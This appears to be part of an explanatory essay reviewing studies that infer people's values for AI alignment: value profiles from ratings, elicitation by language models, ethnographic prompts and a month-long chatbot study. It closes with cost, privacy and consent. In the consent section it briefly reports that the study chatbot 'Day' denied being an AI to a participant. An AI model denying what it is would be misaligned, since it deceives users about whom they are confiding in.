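The loss is calculated as it is for a reward model, but here it is measured in bits. Suppose the woman rates replies as acceptable or unacceptable. With no information about her, the decoder assigns her actual answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. With her past ratings, it assigns 80% and the loss falls to 0.32 bits, so the ratings contain 0.68 bits of usable information. With a profile instead, it assigns 70% and the loss is 0.51 bits, so the profile keeps 0.49 bits, or about 72%, of the usable information in the ratings.

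The real results were similar. Across four large datasets, past ratings predicted new ones best, and profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the ratings' usable information. Three datasets contain people's ratings of political questions, hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations. In the fourth, ValuePrism, each "rater" is a written value, not a person. Demographic facts usually added little, but party affiliation strongly predicted ratings of the political questions.

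These profiles come from ratings, not from fieldwork or interviews. The encoder has no contact with the person, so any reason it gives for a rating is a guess. If the woman rejected every reply that suggested a loan, the encoder might write that she distrusts her brother with money. The decoder would then correctly predict that she will reject the next such reply, but based on a reason she would find insulting. A profile could also predict well by describing how someone uses the rating scale, which is not a value. Keeping 70% of the information in the ratings does not necessarily mean keeping 70% of what there is to know about the person's values.

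The format still has a practical advantage over a reward model's weights, because the woman could read her profile and correct it. Sorensen and colleagues found that the decoder changed its predictions in sensible ways when the wording of a profile changed. They also sorted raters into groups, each with a shared profile. For the political questions and the toxic conversations, eight group profiles predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did, which suggests that people disagreed in only a few main ways.

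A developer could also write a profile from an interview. Park and colleagues' success with bullet-point summaries of interviews suggests that it might work.

### Group discussions and questions from a model

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to discuss examples of what a chatbot might write, and used their reactions to develop rules for how it should behave. The researchers concluded that discussing concrete outputs brought out views about right and wrong that people might not have stated if asked for principles.

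Discussion lets people question a rule before anyone applies it. If married women in the Kenyan woman's county discussed the rule against loans between siblings, one might object that her brother had insisted on a contract, and the group could add an exception. The revised rule would be more accurate, but no one could tell from it who had objected or how many had agreed unless the researchers recorded that too.

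Language models can also question people one at a time. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model ask open questions or invent difficult cases, then use the answers to predict the person's decisions. One topic was when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The answers were often more useful for prediction than instructions people wrote unaided or examples they labelled. Participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

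The last finding is both a strength and a problem, because a question about a starving child may remind someone of an exception they already believed in or lead them to construct one on the spot. The model's predictions could improve either way, since it would be predicting the views of the person it had just questioned.

### Automating thick description

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, propose using language models to write and process thick descriptions in much larger numbers than anthropologists could. They argue that large institutions have relied on numbers because nobody could read a long account of every citizen, patient or user, whereas language models can. The paper reports no experiment, and it sets out five difficulties.

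| Difficulty | How it might arise in the woman's case |
|---|---|
| Meaning depends on context | Hiding a phone means little unless the record shows who was calling |
| An act has no single correct interpretation | Her brother may see tact where his wife sees an insult |
| Both lived experience and outside analysis matter | She talks about "stuck" requests, an anthropologist about reciprocity |
| What something means differs from how much it matters | "I become his bank" explains her objection but not its strength |
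| Meanings change | Loans between siblings may become ordinary if everyone starts using loan apps |

The most concrete suggestion from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding, in which researchers define a feature of a text and record how strongly it appears, for instance from 0 to 3. Social scientists already use language models to apply such schemes. Kommers and colleagues want a model to also invent a scheme to suit each new situation, with human experts coding some of the same material as a check.

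This would again produce numbers, though someone could trace each one to a passage of text. A greater problem is that the model can interpret only what somebody recorded. Given only a log of the woman's missed calls, it could write a fluent paragraph about tact between siblings, but it would be inventing the context that is supposed to make the description thick.

Kommers and colleagues also warn that if the project fails, a model may apply one culture's standards everywhere, in prose so varied that nobody notices. They warn that governments could use a successful version to search people's writing for disloyal thoughts. They consider the objection that powerful institutions would probably misuse the technology, and reply that political solutions need the technology to exist first. This reply is weak on surveillance, since a government could start using the tool before anyone had agreed on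 limits.

### Ethnographic notes in a prompt

The closest experiment to training a model on fieldwork put material from field notes in the model's prompt. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) had people play themselves in realistic role-playing games that required moral decisions. They gave GPT-4o tables of each player's decisions and the circumstances behind them, drawn from the players' notes and the researchers' ethnographic field notes. They also gave it an anthropological framework for interpreting the tables. The model wrote a moral profile of each player, and the researchers tested whether it could predict the player's answers to new dilemmas.

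The researchers also compared several ways of instructing the model. It predicted better when the instructions led it to connect players' actions with their motives and expertise, which supports the idea that interpretation adds something to a bare list of choices. But a game is much shorter than a year of fieldwork, and players know the consequences aren't real. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and it compared versions of one prompted model.

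No published study appears to have compared a model trained on ethnographic material with one trained on people's preferences, so it is unknown whether the first would give the Kenyan woman better advice.

### A month of chats

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well an AI system could infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, chatted with "Day", a friendly chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged 3.3 hours of chat and 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. Day's instructions did not mention values. Each participant also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire on 19 values and judged the AI system's results in a long interview.

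In one test, an AI system wrote answers on participants' behalf to five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants then rated the answers without knowing what information the system had used for each one. In the table, 0% means "not like me at all" and 100% means "very much like me".

| Basis for the AI system's answers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
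| The participant's questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

A 20-minute questionnaire did nearly as well as hours of conversation, and with 20 people the difference could be due to chance. The ratings also reflected style as well as values, since some participants said that an answer expressed what they believed but not how they would say it.

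The AI system then used the chats to fill in the questionnaire as if it were each participant. It gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match about 17% of answers and be within one point on 33% to 50% of them, depending on how often people chose the ends of the scale. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire.

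Some errors arose because the system assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the system gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the explanation, he began to agree that he didn't think about it. The system scored another participant low on valuing wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. If the Kenyan woman never mentioned returning favours, the system could conclude that she doesn't care about it.

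The questionnaire had errors too. One participant realised from the system's explanations that she had misread some items, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues stress that they measured perceptions, which a persuasive explanation can change, not whether the system was right.

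### Cost, privacy and consent

Richer material takes more of people's time and exposes more of their lives.

| Method | People | Time each person gave | What the material could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph trial | 500 | About 15 minutes | Accounts of faith, pregnancy or family |
| Value profiles | 160 to about 10,000 raters per large dataset | None beyond the existing ratings | Values the person never stated |
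| Park's AI interviews | 1,052 | About 2 hours | A life story |
| Month of chats | 20 | About 3.3 hours of chat, a questionnaire and an interview | Daily life, and details about friends and relatives |
| Classic fieldwork | Often a few families or one village | A year or more of shared daily life | Conduct that people hide from their neighbours |

Yun and colleagues paid each participant about $84, so running the study with 500 people would cost about $42,000 in payments alone. The moral graph trial took about 125 hours of participants' time in total and roughly 17.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It is cheap enough to repeat in many countries, although translation and local recruitment would add to the cost. Value profiles cost even less when the ratings already exist, but annotators who agreed to rate comments may not have agreed to let a model infer their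 values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest group profiles partly for this reason.

Removing names does little to protect people in a small community. Anyone in the woman's village who read about the "dead" battery, the sister-in-law and the school fees would know whose story it was. A researcher can change such details, as Sykes did, but a model trained on the altered account may learn something false. A summary such as a values card is safer to share because it leaves out the story.

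People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Yun's participants signed consent forms, yet in one published exchange Day denied being an AI. Afterwards, 70% of participants said they had not felt uneasy about the analysis of their chats, but 85% were concerned about companies building value profiles. Consent is also easier to withdraw with some formats than with others. Developers can trace a card in a moral graph to the conversations behind it, delete the card and recalculate the ranking. But deleting a transcript does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

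A participant's full consent does not cover the other people in the story. Participants in the month-long study talked about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits. The Kenyan woman could agree to share her interview, but much of it would be about her brother. Researchers could ask for his consent too, but they would have to tell him that she had talked about him, and perhaps that she had lied about her battery being dead.
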